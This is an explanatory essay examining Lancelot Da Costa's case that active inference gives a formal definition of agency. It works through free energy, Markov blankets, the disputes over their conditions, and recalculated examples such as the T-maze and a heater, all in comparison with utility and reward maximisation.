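# Lancelot Da Costa's case for active inference as a formal definition of agency

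## Da Costa's claim and the ideas behind it

Active inference is a mathematical framework for modelling things that sense and act, such as animals, people and robots. An agent in this framework uses one probabilistic model of the world both to perceive and to act. It revises its beliefs to fit what it senses, and it acts to make what it senses fit the model. The framework rests on the free energy principle, which the British neuroscientist Karl Friston put forward in the mid-2000s. Under that principle, any system that persists apart from its surroundings can be described as minimising a measure of surprise about what it senses.

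Lancelot Da Costa, a mathematician who works with Friston, argues that active inference gives a general account of agency, roughly the capacity to control one's actions and use them to influence the world. He starts from physics and probability and treats an agent's goals as part of its model of the world, whereas most formal theories of agency start from a reward or utility that the agent maximises.

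### From pure mathematics to VERSES

Da Costa took a mathematics degree at EPFL in Lausanne and the University of Toronto, a master's in pure mathematics at Cambridge, then a research master's in brain sciences at University College London with Friston and Biswa Sengupta, according to the notes to a podcast interview with him (MLStreetTalk, *MULTI AGENT LEARNING*, 2023). In his doctoral thesis at Imperial College London, *Probabilistic Principles for Biophysics and Neuroscience* (2023), he recalls that a friend at Cambridge told him about the free energy principle, which he did not understand but found "extremely exciting". During his year in London he concluded that the principle was "a physicist's intuition" that still lacked rigorous foundations, and that a mathematician could supply them. So he arranged to be supervised by both Friston and Grigorios Pavliotis, an expert in stochastic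 differential equations (equations of motion with a random term).

He then joined the research lab of VERSES, a company that builds products on active inference. Friston also holds a post there. *Gradient-Free De Novo Learning* (Friston, Parr and colleagues, 2025) lists Da Costa at both VERSES and the ELLIS Institute Tübingen. VERSES has a commercial stake in the framework, and its *Active Inference Research* promotes AXIOM, a program that learns arcade games, as beating Google DeepMind's Dreamer V3. However, Da Costa first presented the paper at the centre of his case in 2022, as a doctoral student, before he joined the company.

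### Utility, reward and the question he asks

Expected utility theory assigns a number, the utility, to each possible outcome, and its ideal agent picks the action with the highest average utility. Suppose a person wants to keep warm, and being warm is worth 10 and being cold 0. Turning on an old boiler reduces utility by 2 and works nine times in ten, so its expected utility is 0.9 × 10 − 2 = 7. Putting on a jumper doesn't reduce utility but is enough only six times in ten, which gives 6, so the person turns on the boiler. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the theory its standard form in 1944, and much of economics builds on it.

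Reinforcement learning is a family of methods in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and shifts towards whatever brings the most reward over time. A heating controller, for example, might earn a point for every minute the room stays at 21 degrees. If the controller only repeats what has already worked, it may never try a setting that would work better, so practitioners often add an extra reward for exploring.

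Da Costa, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Active Inference as a Model of Agency*, point to these additions and ask whether there is "a canonical way to think of agency beyond reward maximisation". They answer yes, under certain physical assumptions about how large-scale biological agents interact with the world. They argue that any behaviour that meets these assumptions minimises the sum of risk and ambiguity. Risk is the gap between the course of events the agent predicts and the one it prefers. Ambiguity is how uncertain its observations would remain even if it knew the external events. Since both terms come from the same derivation, there is no need to add a separate bonus for exploring.

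They treat expected utility as one ingredient of a wider objective, not as a mistake. But in *Addressing the Subsumption Thesis*, Kuhn (2025) compares active inference and expected utility as accounts of agency and gives examples against the idea that the first simply subsumes the second.

### What he has said, and when

The agency paper began as an entry to a 2022 workshop called "Reinforcement Learning as a Model of Agency", and a public version followed in January 2024. In *How active inference could help revolutionise robotics* (2022), Da Costa, Lanillos and colleagues introduced active inference to engineers as "a well-known description of sentient behaviour from neuroscience". The thesis, dated October 2023, has the longest treatment of the underlying physics but leaves out nearly all the applications to artificial intelligence.

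The podcast Machine Learning Street Talk released an interview with Da Costa on 5 November 2023. In its notes, the show states the principle more strongly than his papers do, claiming that "all intelligent agents minimize free energy" without mentioning conditions. This wording may or may not be his. The show also credits him with the view that active inference is safer and easier to explain than black-box AI systems. He has since given a more technical interview on Active Inference Insights, where the host introduced him as the show's first mathematician.

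His fullest later statement is *Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents* (Da Costa, Gavenčiak and colleagues, 2024; revised August 2025). Most of it is a research plan for AI systems that learn models of the world, including models of what other agents prefer. It also restates the theory, and one sentence is blunter than anything in the workshop paper: "There are no native reward or utility functions in active inference". The next clause softens this, since one can still read log probabilities as rewards.

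The wider programme remains contentious. In the abstract for a September 2026 lecture, Maxwell Ramstead, one of Da Costa's co-authors, calls the free energy principle "quite polarizing" and concedes that in some respects it "has yet to live up to the hype" (University of Twente, *Philosophy Colloquium Lecture*, 2026).

### The basic concepts, with one cold room

A **generative model** is a probability distribution over observations, actions and states of the world. It belongs to the agent and can be wrong. *Schema-based active inference supports rapid generalization of experience* (2026) distinguishes it from the "generative process", the physical process that produces the observations.

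In a very small generative model for the person at home, with actions left out for now, the room is either warm (probability 0.8) or cold (0.2). The person shivers with probability 0.9 in a cold room and 0.1 in a warm one. The overall probability of shivering is therefore 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26, and the probability of being comfortable is 0.74.

**Surprise**, as a technical term, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to an observation. With natural logarithms, shivering has a surprise of 1.347 and comfort a surprise of 0.301. Shivering has the higher surprise because the model gives it a lower probability, whether or not the person shivering feels astonished.

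Now the person shivers. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the room is cold rises from 0.2 to 0.18 / 0.26, or about 0.69. This exact calculation is easy with two possible states but infeasible with as many as a real environment has, so the agent works with an approximate belief, written $q(s)$, and improves it.

The **KL divergence** (named for Kullback and Leibler) measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and so how good the approximation is. It is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise, and it depends on which of the two comes first. If the person shivers but still assigns probability 0.2 to the room being cold, the KL divergence from that belief to the correct one is 0.516.

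**Variational free energy** adds the two quantities together. In the notation of *Toward AI That Understands Self and Others* (2026), for an observation $o$ and hidden states $s$,

$$F = D_{KL}[q(s)\,\|\,p(s \mid o)] - \ln p(o).$$

The first term is the error in the belief and the second is the surprise. The first term cannot be negative, so free energy is an upper bound on surprise. Free energy also equals the average of $\ln q(s) - \ln p(s,o)$ under the belief $q$. An agent can work with that expression using only its belief and its model, without first solving the intractable problem. Machine learning researchers use the same quantity with the sign reversed and call it the evidence lower bound.

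In the cold room the numbers go as follows (keeping the same model throughout for simplicity).

| Situation | Belief that the room is cold | Error in belief | Surprise | Free energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shivering, belief unchanged | 0.20 | 0.516 | 1.347 | 1.863 |
| Shivering, belief corrected | 0.69 | 0 | 1.347 | 1.347 |
| Comfortable after heating, belief corrected | 0.03 | 0 | 0.301 | 0.301 |

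The step from the first row to the second is perception, which removes the error but cannot make the shivering itself less surprising. The step to the third row takes an action, turning on the boiler, which changes the observation. The person could also reduce the surprise through learning, by slowly altering the model until it makes cold rooms probable, as somebody might after years in a draughty house.

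The 0.8 for a warm room represents both what the person expects and what the person acts to bring about. In active inference the model supplies the preferences, so the outcomes it treats as more probable are also the ones the agent prefers. This is the least intuitive feature of the framework, and Da Costa's treatment of goals depends on it.

Choosing an action also requires looking ahead, because the boiler takes a while to warm the room. Active inference therefore scores a whole course of action using a second quantity, **expected free energy**, which is the sum of the risk and ambiguity described above.

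All of this assumes a boundary between the person and the room. A **Markov blanket** defines that boundary statistically, as a set of variables that make the inside and the outside independent once their values are known. If the inside is the person's brain activity, the boundary consists of sensory variables (signals from temperature-sensitive nerves) and active variables (commands to the muscles). Someone who knew those signals and commands would learn nothing more about the brain by reading the thermometer on the wall, because every influence between the brain and the room passes through the boundary.

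Da Costa's papers draw the line between agent and outside world in different places. *Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents* draws it around the brain, so the person's own arm counts as part of the outside world, while the illustration in *Active Inference as a Model of Agency* puts both muscles and nervous system inside the agent. He has also revised the definition. In 2021 he applied the independence condition to the system's states at a single moment, but by the time of his thesis he held that the proper condition applies to whole trajectories over a period of time.

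### Two routes to the same framework

Active inference can be reached by two routes, and Da Costa and colleagues present its history as a move from the older to the newer. The older route starts from theories of the brain. In the nineteenth century, Hermann von Helmholtz proposed that perception is unconscious inference. Around the turn of this century, neuroscientists revived the idea as predictive coding, in which the brain predicts its sensory input and uses the errors to correct itself. They then generalised it into the hypothesis that the brain performs Bayesian inference. Active inference added that action serves the same objective as perception and learning. On this account, nerve cells in the person in the cold room predict warm skin, and either a new prediction or a warmer room will remove the mismatch. This is a hypothesis about what brains do, and brains could have worked differently.

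The newer way works downward from physics, and it is the one Da Costa has spent most of his effort on. Da Costa begins the thesis with a general equation of motion,

$$\dot{x}_t = f(x_t) + w_t,$$

where $x_t$ is the state of everything under study (person, room and boiler together), $f$ is the part of the motion that follows a known rule, and $w_t$ is random noise. Nothing in the equation mentions brains, beliefs or goals. He then supposes that the whole system settles into a stable statistical pattern, and that a Markov blanket separates some part of it from the rest. A person whose body stays near 37 degrees through the winter is a fair picture of such a part, but his own example is a cell. Under further conditions he proves that the internal states encode probabilistic beliefs about the external ones, and that the active states push the system back towards its usual range after a disturbance.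 The thing behaves "as if" it were steering towards preferred states. Researchers call this body of mathematics **Bayesian mechanics**, since it redescribes physical motion as inference.

The downward route starts from what Da Costa and colleagues call a "tautology". If a probability distribution describes a system and its surroundings, the system's most likely behaviour is the one to which the distribution gives the highest probability. If the distribution is read as a model of the world, the system seems to gather evidence for its model. Critics who say that nothing could refute the free energy principle are referring to this step. The results about belief and action also require assumptions about the form of the motion. Much of the thesis assumes that the noise at each instant is independent of earlier noise, which suits molecules but, Da Costa acknowledges, is "not fit for purpose" for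 complex organisms.

### Description, normative framework, definition

Da Costa calls what he offers a "description" and a "normative framework". Neither term means the same as "definition of an agent", and the difference affects how much he has to prove.

A description in this sense is a way of writing down existing behaviour. If the person keeping warm satisfies the assumptions, the mathematics of free energy fits what they do, whether or not anything in their head computes a free energy. Da Costa calls the description "canonical", presumably in the mathematical sense that it follows from the structure of the problem without arbitrary choices.

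A normative framework instead starts with a model and derives what an agent with that model would do, as an engineer would when using active inference to program a heating controller. *Design, Cups, and Blankets* (2026) explains "normative", in this non-moral sense, as making claims about the form that adaptive behaviour must take, whatever the agent is made of. *Free Energy Principle*, a page on the Alignment Forum (a discussion site for AI safety researchers), makes much the same distinction between active inference as an explanatory theory and as an agent architecture that competes with reinforcement learning.

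A definition of agency would have to settle which things besides people are agents, and whether a thermostat, a boiler or a draught is one. Some advocates of the free energy principle make claims of this kind, and define intelligence as a system's capacity to generate evidence for its own existence. The agency paper is more modest. Its one numbered definition is of a "precise" agent, whose observations and actions are fully determined by the course of the external world, and it uses the word "agent" without defining it. Da Costa and colleagues then define agency as "the process through which an agent makes and executes decisions". Neither definition mentions free energy, which enters later, in a result about systems that the modeller has already divided into agent and environment.

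The paper's central statement is that if something is an agent of this sort, then its behaviour minimises expected free energy. A definition also needs the converse, that whatever fits this description is an agent. Da Costa and colleagues remark that their initial set-up, before they add the requirement of precision, could describe particles in a heat bath just as well as it describes people.

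## How the definition of an agent is derived from physics

Da Costa's argument from physics to agency has two parts. A 2021 theorem gives conditions under which the inside of a system encodes a belief about the outside. The agency paper, which does not use this theorem, derives expected free energy from assumptions about how an agent's actions relate to its surroundings.

### When the inside of a system encodes a belief

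In *Bayesian Mechanics for Stationary Processes* (2021), Da Costa, Friston and colleagues divide the world into an external state $s$, a boundary state $b$ and an internal state $m$. They give the example of a bacterium, whose boundary is its membrane and some protein filaments. They assume that the whole system has settled into a steady state, where the probabilities of its states no longer change, and that these probabilities form a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. They also assume that the boundary is a Markov blanket.

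For a Gaussian, one can read the blanket off the precision matrix, which is the inverse of the covariance matrix. A zero entry means that two variables are independent given all the others. Their example has one variable of each kind, in the order $s$, $b$, $m$:

$$\Pi = \begin{bmatrix} 2 & 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 2 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 & 2 \end{bmatrix}$$

The zeros in the corners of the matrix represent the blanket. Inverting the matrix shows that for any boundary value $b$, the average external and internal states are both $-b/2$. Knowing the average internal state is therefore enough to work out the average external state.

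Da Costa and colleagues call the function from the average internal state to the average external state a synchronisation map. They prove that it exists if and only if any two boundary states with the same average internal state also have the same average external state. For example, many retinal images can produce the same pattern of brain activity, as long as those images come, on average, from the same scene. If the couplings are random and there are at least as many internal variables as boundary variables, the condition holds with probability 1.

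They then assign each internal state a belief, which is a Gaussian centred on the external state that the map pairs with it. The Gaussian has the same variance as the true distribution of $s$ given $b$. In the example, internal state $m$ encodes the belief that the external state is near $m$, with variance 0.5. The true distribution is centred at $-b/2$, so the belief is exactly right when the internal state equals its average given $b$ and wrong otherwise.

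The errors can be large. Suppose $b = 2$, so that the average internal state is −1. The actual internal state fluctuates around −1 with variance 0.5, and when it is 0, the KL divergence between the belief and the truth is 1 nat (the unit of information for natural logarithms). The error averaged over the fluctuations is 0.5 nats, however long the system runs. Da Costa and colleagues compare this averaging to the way neuroscientists average a brain's response over many repetitions of a stimulus.

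Splitting the boundary into sensory and active variables extends the result to action. Given the sensory state, the average active and internal states minimise variational free energy. When the steady state is Gaussian, this amounts to keeping the system near a set point, much as common industrial controllers do, with a penalty for deviations that depends on the covariances. For other steady states, fitting a Gaussian around a peak of the distribution gives approximate inference.

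### The dispute over the conditions

In 2013 Friston suggested that a physical system has a Markov blanket whenever its inside and outside affect each other only through its boundary, an arrangement known as sparse coupling. Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020), in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, showed with counterexamples that neither property implies the other. They also proved that the central lemma in Friston's 2013 argument is wrong when taken at face value.

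The 2021 paper has its own example of a blanket without sparse coupling. Da Costa and colleagues add a motion to the three-variable system above that circulates through states of equal probability. The precision matrix stays the same, so the blanket remains, but the inside and outside now affect each other directly.

Friston, Da Costa and Parr replied in *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle* (2020) that the principle applies only to blankets that emerge from sparse coupling, and conceded that early formulations hadn't made this explicit. This restriction narrows the claim but leaves open how often sparse coupling produces a blanket.

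Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021), in *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, studied that question in very simple systems, with linear equations and weak couplings. The blanket holds to a first approximation but generally breaks at the next order, because the inside and the outside both respond to the same boundary variables, which leaves them correlated. Exceptions include loops where influence runs in one direction and systems with two layers of boundary. The derivation they examined also requires that no circulating motion couples the different parts of the system, which forces the agent and the environment to influence each other symmetrically. They consider such symmetry very unusual for living things. However, they found that a synchronisation map exists in many linear systems, with or without a blanket.

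Their other objection is that earlier papers treated the rate of change of an average state as if it were the average rate of change at a given boundary state, when the two can differ completely. In one two-variable example from Aguilera and colleagues, the system spirals in towards a point while the average flow leads away from it. They compare this to evolution, where a population may maximise fitness on average, but knowing this helps very little in predicting what one animal will do next.

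This objection does not affect the 2021 correspondence between averages, but it weakens the claim that the system carries out inference from moment to moment. Da Costa and colleagues themselves report that free energy can rise temporarily after a disturbance when circulating motion dominates. In a separate reply, *Some Minimal Notes on Notation and Minima* (2022), Ramstead and Sakthivadivel accepted that earlier papers were ambiguous about this motion but argued that the critics had misread how surprise relates to free energy.

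Heins and Da Costa (2022), in *Sparse coupling and Markov blankets*, worked out when sparse coupling does give a blanket. They assume that no circulating motion links the external and sensory variables to the active and internal ones. With a Gaussian steady state and linear dynamics, a blanket then exists exactly when

$$Q_{\text{ext,sens}}\, H_{\text{sens,int}} = 0,$$

where $Q$ is the circulating coupling between external and sensory variables and $H$ is the statistical dependence between sensory and internal ones. They state their "general agreement" with the critics that sparse coupling is not enough in general. However, they expect the product to vanish in large systems, where most entries of both matrices should be zero. Two lists of ten numbers, each with three non-zero entries in random places, have no overlap 29% of the time. For lists of a thousand numbers the figure is 99%.

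This argument depends on the entries being scattered at random. In a real cell, an external molecule and an internal one may both couple to the same patch of membrane, which would make the overlap systematic. A boundary thicker than the range of the interactions would avoid this problem, which is consistent with the two-layer exception. Heins and Da Costa leave checking realistic models to future work.

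Some evidence against them appeared the same year. In *Knitting a Markov blanket is hard when you are out-of-equilibrium*, which Heins co-authored, Aguilera, Poc-López and colleagues (2022) tested a pair of coupled chaotic systems and a network of interacting binary units. Sparse connections did not guarantee a blanket in either. The further the network was from equilibrium, the further it was from having a blanket, which is awkward for a theory of living things that operate far from equilibrium.

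Da Costa later defined blankets over whole trajectories, which removes part of the difficulty. If no variable's motion depends on both the inside and the outside, and each variable has its own independent noise, then the probability of a trajectory splits into an external factor and an internal one. With suitable starting conditions, the inside and outside are then independent given the boundary's full history. But the 2021 theorem requires a blanket at each moment. Da Costa relies on a conjecture that trajectory blankets imply momentary ones in large enough nonlinear systems, for which he cites only "partial demonstrations".

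### From trajectories to expected free energy

The agency paper avoids this dispute because its derivation does not assume a Gaussian, a steady state or a Markov blanket. It also gets no support from the 2021 theorem. Da Costa and colleagues set aside what the agent represents, so a "prediction" in the derivation is a conditional probability of the physical process and may not match anything the agent believes.

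The derivation divides the world into three processes that unfold together over time: external events $s$, the agent's observations $o$, and its autonomous process $a$, which covers whatever the agent controls. $P$ is a single probability distribution over all possible joint histories of these processes. A decision is a choice of future $a$. Every probability below is conditional on the agent's past at the time of the decision, which the formulas omit for brevity.

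Da Costa and colleagues then assume a precise agent, so that the full course of external events determines both $o$ and $a$. They reason that people are large enough to obey classical mechanics, without the random jostling that affects molecules. Classical mechanics alone doesn't guarantee that external events determine an agent's behaviour, because that behaviour also depends on the agent's own starting state. For example, two clocks set an hour apart can sit in identical rooms, and you can't tell the time on the dial from the room's history unless that history includes details such as the light reflected from the hands. Da Costa and colleagues assume that a sufficiently detailed description of the environment always exists.

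The remaining assumption is that the possible histories are countable, as they are with finitely many time steps and finitely many states. This lets the proof use ordinary probabilities. They expect the result to extend to continuous motion by a limiting argument, which they leave for later.

The derivation starts from the rules of conditional probability. For any distribution at all,

$$-\log P(a) = \mathbb{E}\big[\log P(o \mid s,a) + \log P(s \mid a) - \log P(a \mid s,o) - \log P(s,o)\big],$$

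where the average runs over the external events and observations that might accompany action $a$. A lemma then removes two of the four terms. For a precise agent, the external events leave no doubt about the observations, so $P(o \mid s,a) = 1$ and its logarithm is zero. They leave no doubt about the action either, so $\log P(a \mid s,o)$ is also zero. What remains is the expected free energy $G$:

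$$-\log P(a) = \mathbb{E}\big[\log P(s \mid a) - \log P(s,o)\big] = G(a).$$

Da Costa and colleagues read $P(s,o \mid a)$ as the agent's predictions and $P(s,o)$ as its preferences (whether a probability deserves the name "preference" is a separate question). On this reading, the lower the expected free energy of a course of action, the more likely the agent is to take it. Writing $P(s,o)$ as $P(s)\,P(o \mid s)$ splits the expression into risk and ambiguity:

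$$G(a) = \underbrace{D_{KL}\big[P(s \mid a)\,\|\,P(s)\big]}_{\text{risk}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[-\log P(o \mid s)\big]}_{\text{ambiguity}}.$$

### The identity applied to a heater

The mathematics is correct, but the assumption behind the lemma also makes its result trivial. If external events determine the observations, then $P(o \mid s) = 1$ for every history that can occur, so ambiguity is always zero.

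For example, suppose a room is cold with probability 1/4, and its heater switches on exactly when the room is cold. The heater's thermometer always reads correctly. The room's temperature determines both the reading and the switch, so the heater is a precise agent.

The heater is on with probability 1/4, so the left-hand side of the identity for "on" is $-\log(1/4) = \log 4$, or about 1.39 nats. On the right-hand side, the room is certainly cold if the heater is on but is cold with probability 1/4 overall, so the risk is $1 \times \log\big(1 / \tfrac{1}{4}\big) = \log 4$. The ambiguity is zero, so the two sides are equal. For "off", both sides equal $\log(4/3)$, about 0.29 nats.

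For any precise agent, the risk of an action and its surprise are the same quantity. The events compatible with action $a$ have total probability $P(a)$. Learning that $a$ occurred rules out all other events and multiplies the probability of each remaining one by $1/P(a)$. Risk is the average logarithm of that factor, which is $-\log P(a)$, the surprise of the action. The derived result therefore equates the surprise of an action with itself.

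The answer is the same when the cold has more than one possible cause. Suppose the room can be cold because of frost or because of an open window, each with probability 1/8. When the heater is on, each cause has probability 1/2, and the risk is again $\log\big(\tfrac{1}{2} / \tfrac{1}{8}\big) = \log 4$. If the heater has a sensor that distinguishes the two causes, its observations provide an information gain of $\log 2$. But each observation is also rarer, with probability 1/8 instead of 1/4, and this cancels the gain exactly.

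This affects two of the paper's main claims. The first is that risk plus ambiguity makes a separate exploration bonus unnecessary, but under the paper's assumptions ambiguity is always zero and risk depends only on how often the agent takes the action. The second is that any reinforcement learning agent meeting the assumptions behaves like an active inference agent under some prediction and preference models. This is true, but one can always get such models from the statistics of the agent's own behaviour.

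In *Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents*, Da Costa and colleagues restate the result for internal and active paths together, with probabilities proportional to $\exp(-G)$ "at the scale of classical mechanics". If that phrase implies the same assumption of precision, the same calculation applies.

### The simulation algorithm

When Da Costa and colleagues simulate an agent, they proceed differently. The modeller writes down a prediction model, which gives the probable events and observations under each action, and a preference model, which gives the events and observations the agent prefers. At each time step the algorithm then

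1. updates the preferences in light of what has happened so far;
2. works out, for every possible sequence of future actions, which events and observations to expect;
3. computes the expected free energy of each sequence from the two models;
4. converts these scores into probabilities, so that a lower score gives a higher probability, and takes the most probable next action.

Here the models can include noisy observations, so ambiguity can be positive and change what the agent does. Suppose someone chooses between the kitchen and the bedroom, and the preference model gives each room probability 1/2. The kitchen thermometer is steady, while the bedroom one flickers at random between two readings. Going to either room has a risk of $\log 2$. Ambiguity is zero in the kitchen and $\log 2$ in the bedroom, so the expected free energies are $\log 2$ and $\log 4$. Taking $\exp(-G)$ gives 1/2 and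 1/4, which rescale to probabilities of 2/3 for the kitchen and 1/3 for the bedroom. Da Costa and colleagues compare this tendency to avoid ambiguity with looking for lost keys under the streetlight, where it is easiest to see.

This decision rule has consequences of its own, but the derivation doesn't support it. In the derivation, the preference distribution is the one that the agent's behaviour produces on average. Here the modeller set it to 1/2 for each room, but an agent that chose at random with the computed probabilities would be in the kitchen 2/3 of the time. Da Costa and colleagues require the two models to agree where they overlap, for instance on how events produce observations, but they don't require the preferences to match the resulting behaviour. If they did, the modeller could no longer choose the goals freely.

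Adjusting the preferences to match wouldn't restore the identity either. Suppose the person goes to the bedroom with probability $p$, and the preference model gives the bedroom that same probability. The surprise and the risk of going there are both $-\log p$. But the flickering thermometer adds an ambiguity of $\log 2$, so the expected free energy is too large by $\log 2$ whatever $p$ is. With noisy observations, the identity holds only if, on average, the uncertainty about observations equals the remaining uncertainty about the action. Precision guarantees this by making both zero.

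The paper's demonstration has a related problem. In a T-shaped maze, one upper arm pays $1,000, the other costs $1,000, and a coloured cue at the bottom shows which is which. Da Costa and colleagues say the agent goes to the cue first partly because staying in the middle is more ambiguous. But as they describe the maze, the agent's location and the reward's position together determine what the agent observes. Ambiguity is therefore zero everywhere in the maze by their formula, so it can't be the reason the agent visits the cue.

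The algorithm can still be useful. Biehl and colleagues similarly said that their own critique does not affect work that assumes from the outset that an agent minimises expected free energy.

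## Goals and preferences as probabilities, compared with utility and reward

To choose actions, an active inference agent needs a **preference distribution**, a probability distribution that gives higher probability to what the agent prefers. It can cover single observations, external events or whole courses of events.

### Utility as a log probability

The mathematician Lionel Levine compares two formal descriptions of an agent, the utility maximiser and the "active predictor" of active inference (Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*). Both agents have a model of how their actions change the world and revise their beliefs as observations arrive. The utility maximiser applies Bayes' rule exactly, while the active predictor picks the closest approximation it can find within a limited family of beliefs.

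The utility maximiser's goal is a function $u$ that gives each possible history a number. The active predictor's goal is a distribution $g$ over observations. If $x_t$ is the observation at time $t$, the translation is

$$u = \sum_t \log g(x_t).$$

To turn utilities into a goal distribution, one exponentiates them and rescales the results to add up to 1. For the person in the cold room, being warm had a utility of 10 and being cold had a utility of 0, so the goal distribution gives warmth a probability of $e^{10}/(e^{10}+1)$, or 0.99995. Any bounded utility on observations can be converted this way. Da Costa's preference distributions cover whole courses of events, so they can express a preference for a warm evening after a cold walk, which Levine's version can't do because it scores each moment separately.

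Expected utility theory also gives a reason to believe that the numbers exist. Von Neumann and Morgenstern started from an agent's choices between lotteries, which are probability distributions over outcomes. They assumed that the agent can compare any two lotteries, that its preferences contain no cycles, that small changes in probability don't abruptly reverse its preferences, and that mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, leaves their ranking unchanged (the independence axiom). They proved that such an agent behaves as if it maximised the average of some utility function. The function is unique except for its zero point and unit.

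Da Costa's derivation contains no equivalent theorem. It assumes a probability distribution and labels part of it the agent's preferences. An agent that minimises risk can also violate the independence axiom. Suppose the preference distribution gives tea and coffee probability 1/2 each, and the agent can see which one it gets, so ambiguity is zero. Choosing either drink for certain has a risk of $\log 2$. Tossing a coin between them has a risk of zero, because the predicted distribution then equals the preferred one. The agent is indifferent between tea and coffee but strictly prefers the coin toss, which no expected utility maximiser would do.

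This happens because risk measures the distance to a target distribution. A utility maximiser tries to get as much as possible of what it likes, whereas a risk minimiser tries to get outcomes in the preferred proportions.

### What the information term adds

Levine writes the active predictor's score for a policy $\pi$ (a rule for choosing actions) as

$$\mathcal{F}(\pi) = \sum_t \mathbb{E}\big[-\log g(x_t)\big] - \sum_t I(z_t; x_t).$$

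Lower scores are better. The first sum is expected utility with the sign reversed. In the second, $I(z_t;x_t)$ is how much the agent expects to learn about the hidden state $z_t$ of the world from the observation $x_t$. Risk plus ambiguity is an upper bound on a score of this kind. If the agent replaced its goal distribution with its own predictions and dropped the information term, it would seek out the most predictable place, such as a dark, quiet room.

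A utility maximiser also values information, but only for what the information lets it do later. It has to plan ahead to work out that value. Levine describes the information term as a substitute for this planning that takes less computation.

Wei (2024), working at VERSES, makes the comparison precise in *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs*. Wei defines the value of information as the gap in reward between the best possible reward-seeking agent and a naive one that plans as if it could never update its beliefs. The standard active inference agent plans like the naive one but receives a bonus for information. Wei proves a bound on how much less reward this agent collects than the best agent, and shows that the bonus helps to close the gap but can also distract the agent from collecting reward. On this analysis, the bonus approximates the value of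 information, which ideal reward maximisation already includes.

Cooper and Velasquez (2026) argue in *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for rho-POMDPs* that active inference fixes the weight of the information bonus at 1, since one nat of information counts for exactly as much as one unit of log preference. They tested this weight on tasks where an agent gives up some reward to make observations before committing to an answer. In a grid world, the agent succeeded 66.5% of the time, against 2.5% for the comparison planner. When they varied the weight in five environments, a weight of 1 earned the most reward in two of them and 0.5 did in the other three. In the simplest environment, where the penalty for a mistake was no larger than the reward for a success, the agent explored too much.

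The weight of 1 also depends on the unit of reward, so the derivation fixes it only after someone has chosen the scale of the preferences. Cooper and Velasquez put the reward numbers directly into the formula. Recording the same rewards in cents instead of dollars would make each number a hundred times larger, and a nat of information would then be worth one cent instead of one dollar. This makes no difference to an expected utility maximiser, but it can change what an active inference agent does.

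### When active inference maximises reward

Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference*, make this scale explicit. They set the preference for a state $s$ with reward $R(s)$ to

$$C_\beta(s) \propto \exp(\beta R(s)),$$

where $\beta$ controls how strongly the agent prefers rewarding states. They then ask when the agent's actions are Bellman optimal, which means that no other way of acting would bring more expected reward from any situation.

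Whether active inference maximizes reward depends on how far ahead the agent plans and which version it uses. The standard version is optimal when the agent plans one step ahead, but not always when it plans further. A newer version called sophisticated inference is optimal over any finite number of steps. Both results assume that the agent already knows the reward function and how its actions change the world, that its inferences are exact, and that $\beta$ tends to infinity.

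The standard version falls short because it scores fixed sequences of actions and adds up the weights of all the sequences that begin with a given action, even those the agent would abandon after seeing the result of the first step. Sophisticated inference works backwards from the last step and assumes that the agent will choose well in whatever situation it reaches.

As $\beta$ grows, differences in reward outweigh everything else in the expected free energy. The remaining terms only break ties, favouring actions that keep options open and yield informative observations. Active inference therefore provably matches optimal reward maximisation in the limit where its distinctive terms have almost no weight.

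### The T-maze, recalculated

The agency paper's T-maze is the main example in which Da Costa's agent does better than a reward maximiser. The agent starts in the middle and has two moves. It doesn't know which upper arm pays $1,000 per time step and which costs $1,000, but it could find out from the cue at the bottom.

Da Costa and colleagues report that the active inference agent visits the cue and then collects $1,000 for certain. Their reward maximiser computes an expected reward of zero everywhere, so it chooses its first move at random and stays in the middle a quarter of the time. A third agent, which maximises reward plus information gain, always leaves the middle but is indifferent between trying an arm and reading the cue. They conclude that active inference is sensitive to information and risk-averse, while reward maximisation is neither.

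However, their reward maximiser looks only one step ahead. If it planned both moves, its expected total from staying in the middle first would be $0, because its second move would still be a guess. Going to the cue first would earn nothing on that move and $1,000 on the next. Going to an arm first also has an expected total of $1,000, because the maximiser is equally likely to win $1,000 twice or to lose $1,000 and then win it back. It would therefore leave the middle even without a bonus for information.

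What does the active inference agent do under the stated model? There are eight external states, one for each combination of four locations and two possible positions of the reward. I take the log preference for a state to equal its payoff in dollars, up to a constant. (The paper prints the opposite sign, which would make the losing arm the preferred one and looks like a slip.) The preference distribution is then $P(s) = e^{R(s)}/Z$, with

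$$Z = 2\,(e^{1000} + e^{-1000} + 2).$$

When the agent moves to a location, it gives each position of the reward probability 1/2. The risk is

$$\sum_{\text{positions}} \tfrac12\Big[\log \tfrac12 - R + \log Z\Big] = \log Z - \log 2 - \mathbb{E}[R].$$

The expected reward $\mathbb{E}[R]$ is zero at every location, so the risk is $\log Z - \log 2$ everywhere, which is almost exactly 1,000 nats. Ambiguity is again zero everywhere.

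| First move | Expected reward of first move | Expected total with both moves planned | Risk of first move | Ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in the middle | $0 | $0 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Go to the cue | $0 | $1,000 for certain | 1,000 | 0 |
| Go to an arm | $0 | $1,000 ($2,000 or $0) | 1,000 | 0 |

On its first move, then, the agent is as indifferent as the short-sighted reward maximiser. Scoring sequences of two moves, as the paper's algorithm does, doesn't help, because every fixed sequence has an expected reward of zero and so all sixteen tie. Under sophisticated inference, the expected free energy is about 2,000 for staying in the middle and about 1,000.7 for both the cue and the arms, so the agent has a reason to leave the middle but no reason to prefer the cue.

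The reported caution therefore needs a further assumption, such as that losing $1,000 is worse than winning $1,000 is good. Da Costa and colleagues note that a reward maximiser would behave cautiously if one changed the loss to −1,001, but object that such tuning is arbitrary. The same change would make their own agent cautious too, by raising the risk of each arm by half a nat, so in both cases the caution comes from the preferences the modeller chose.

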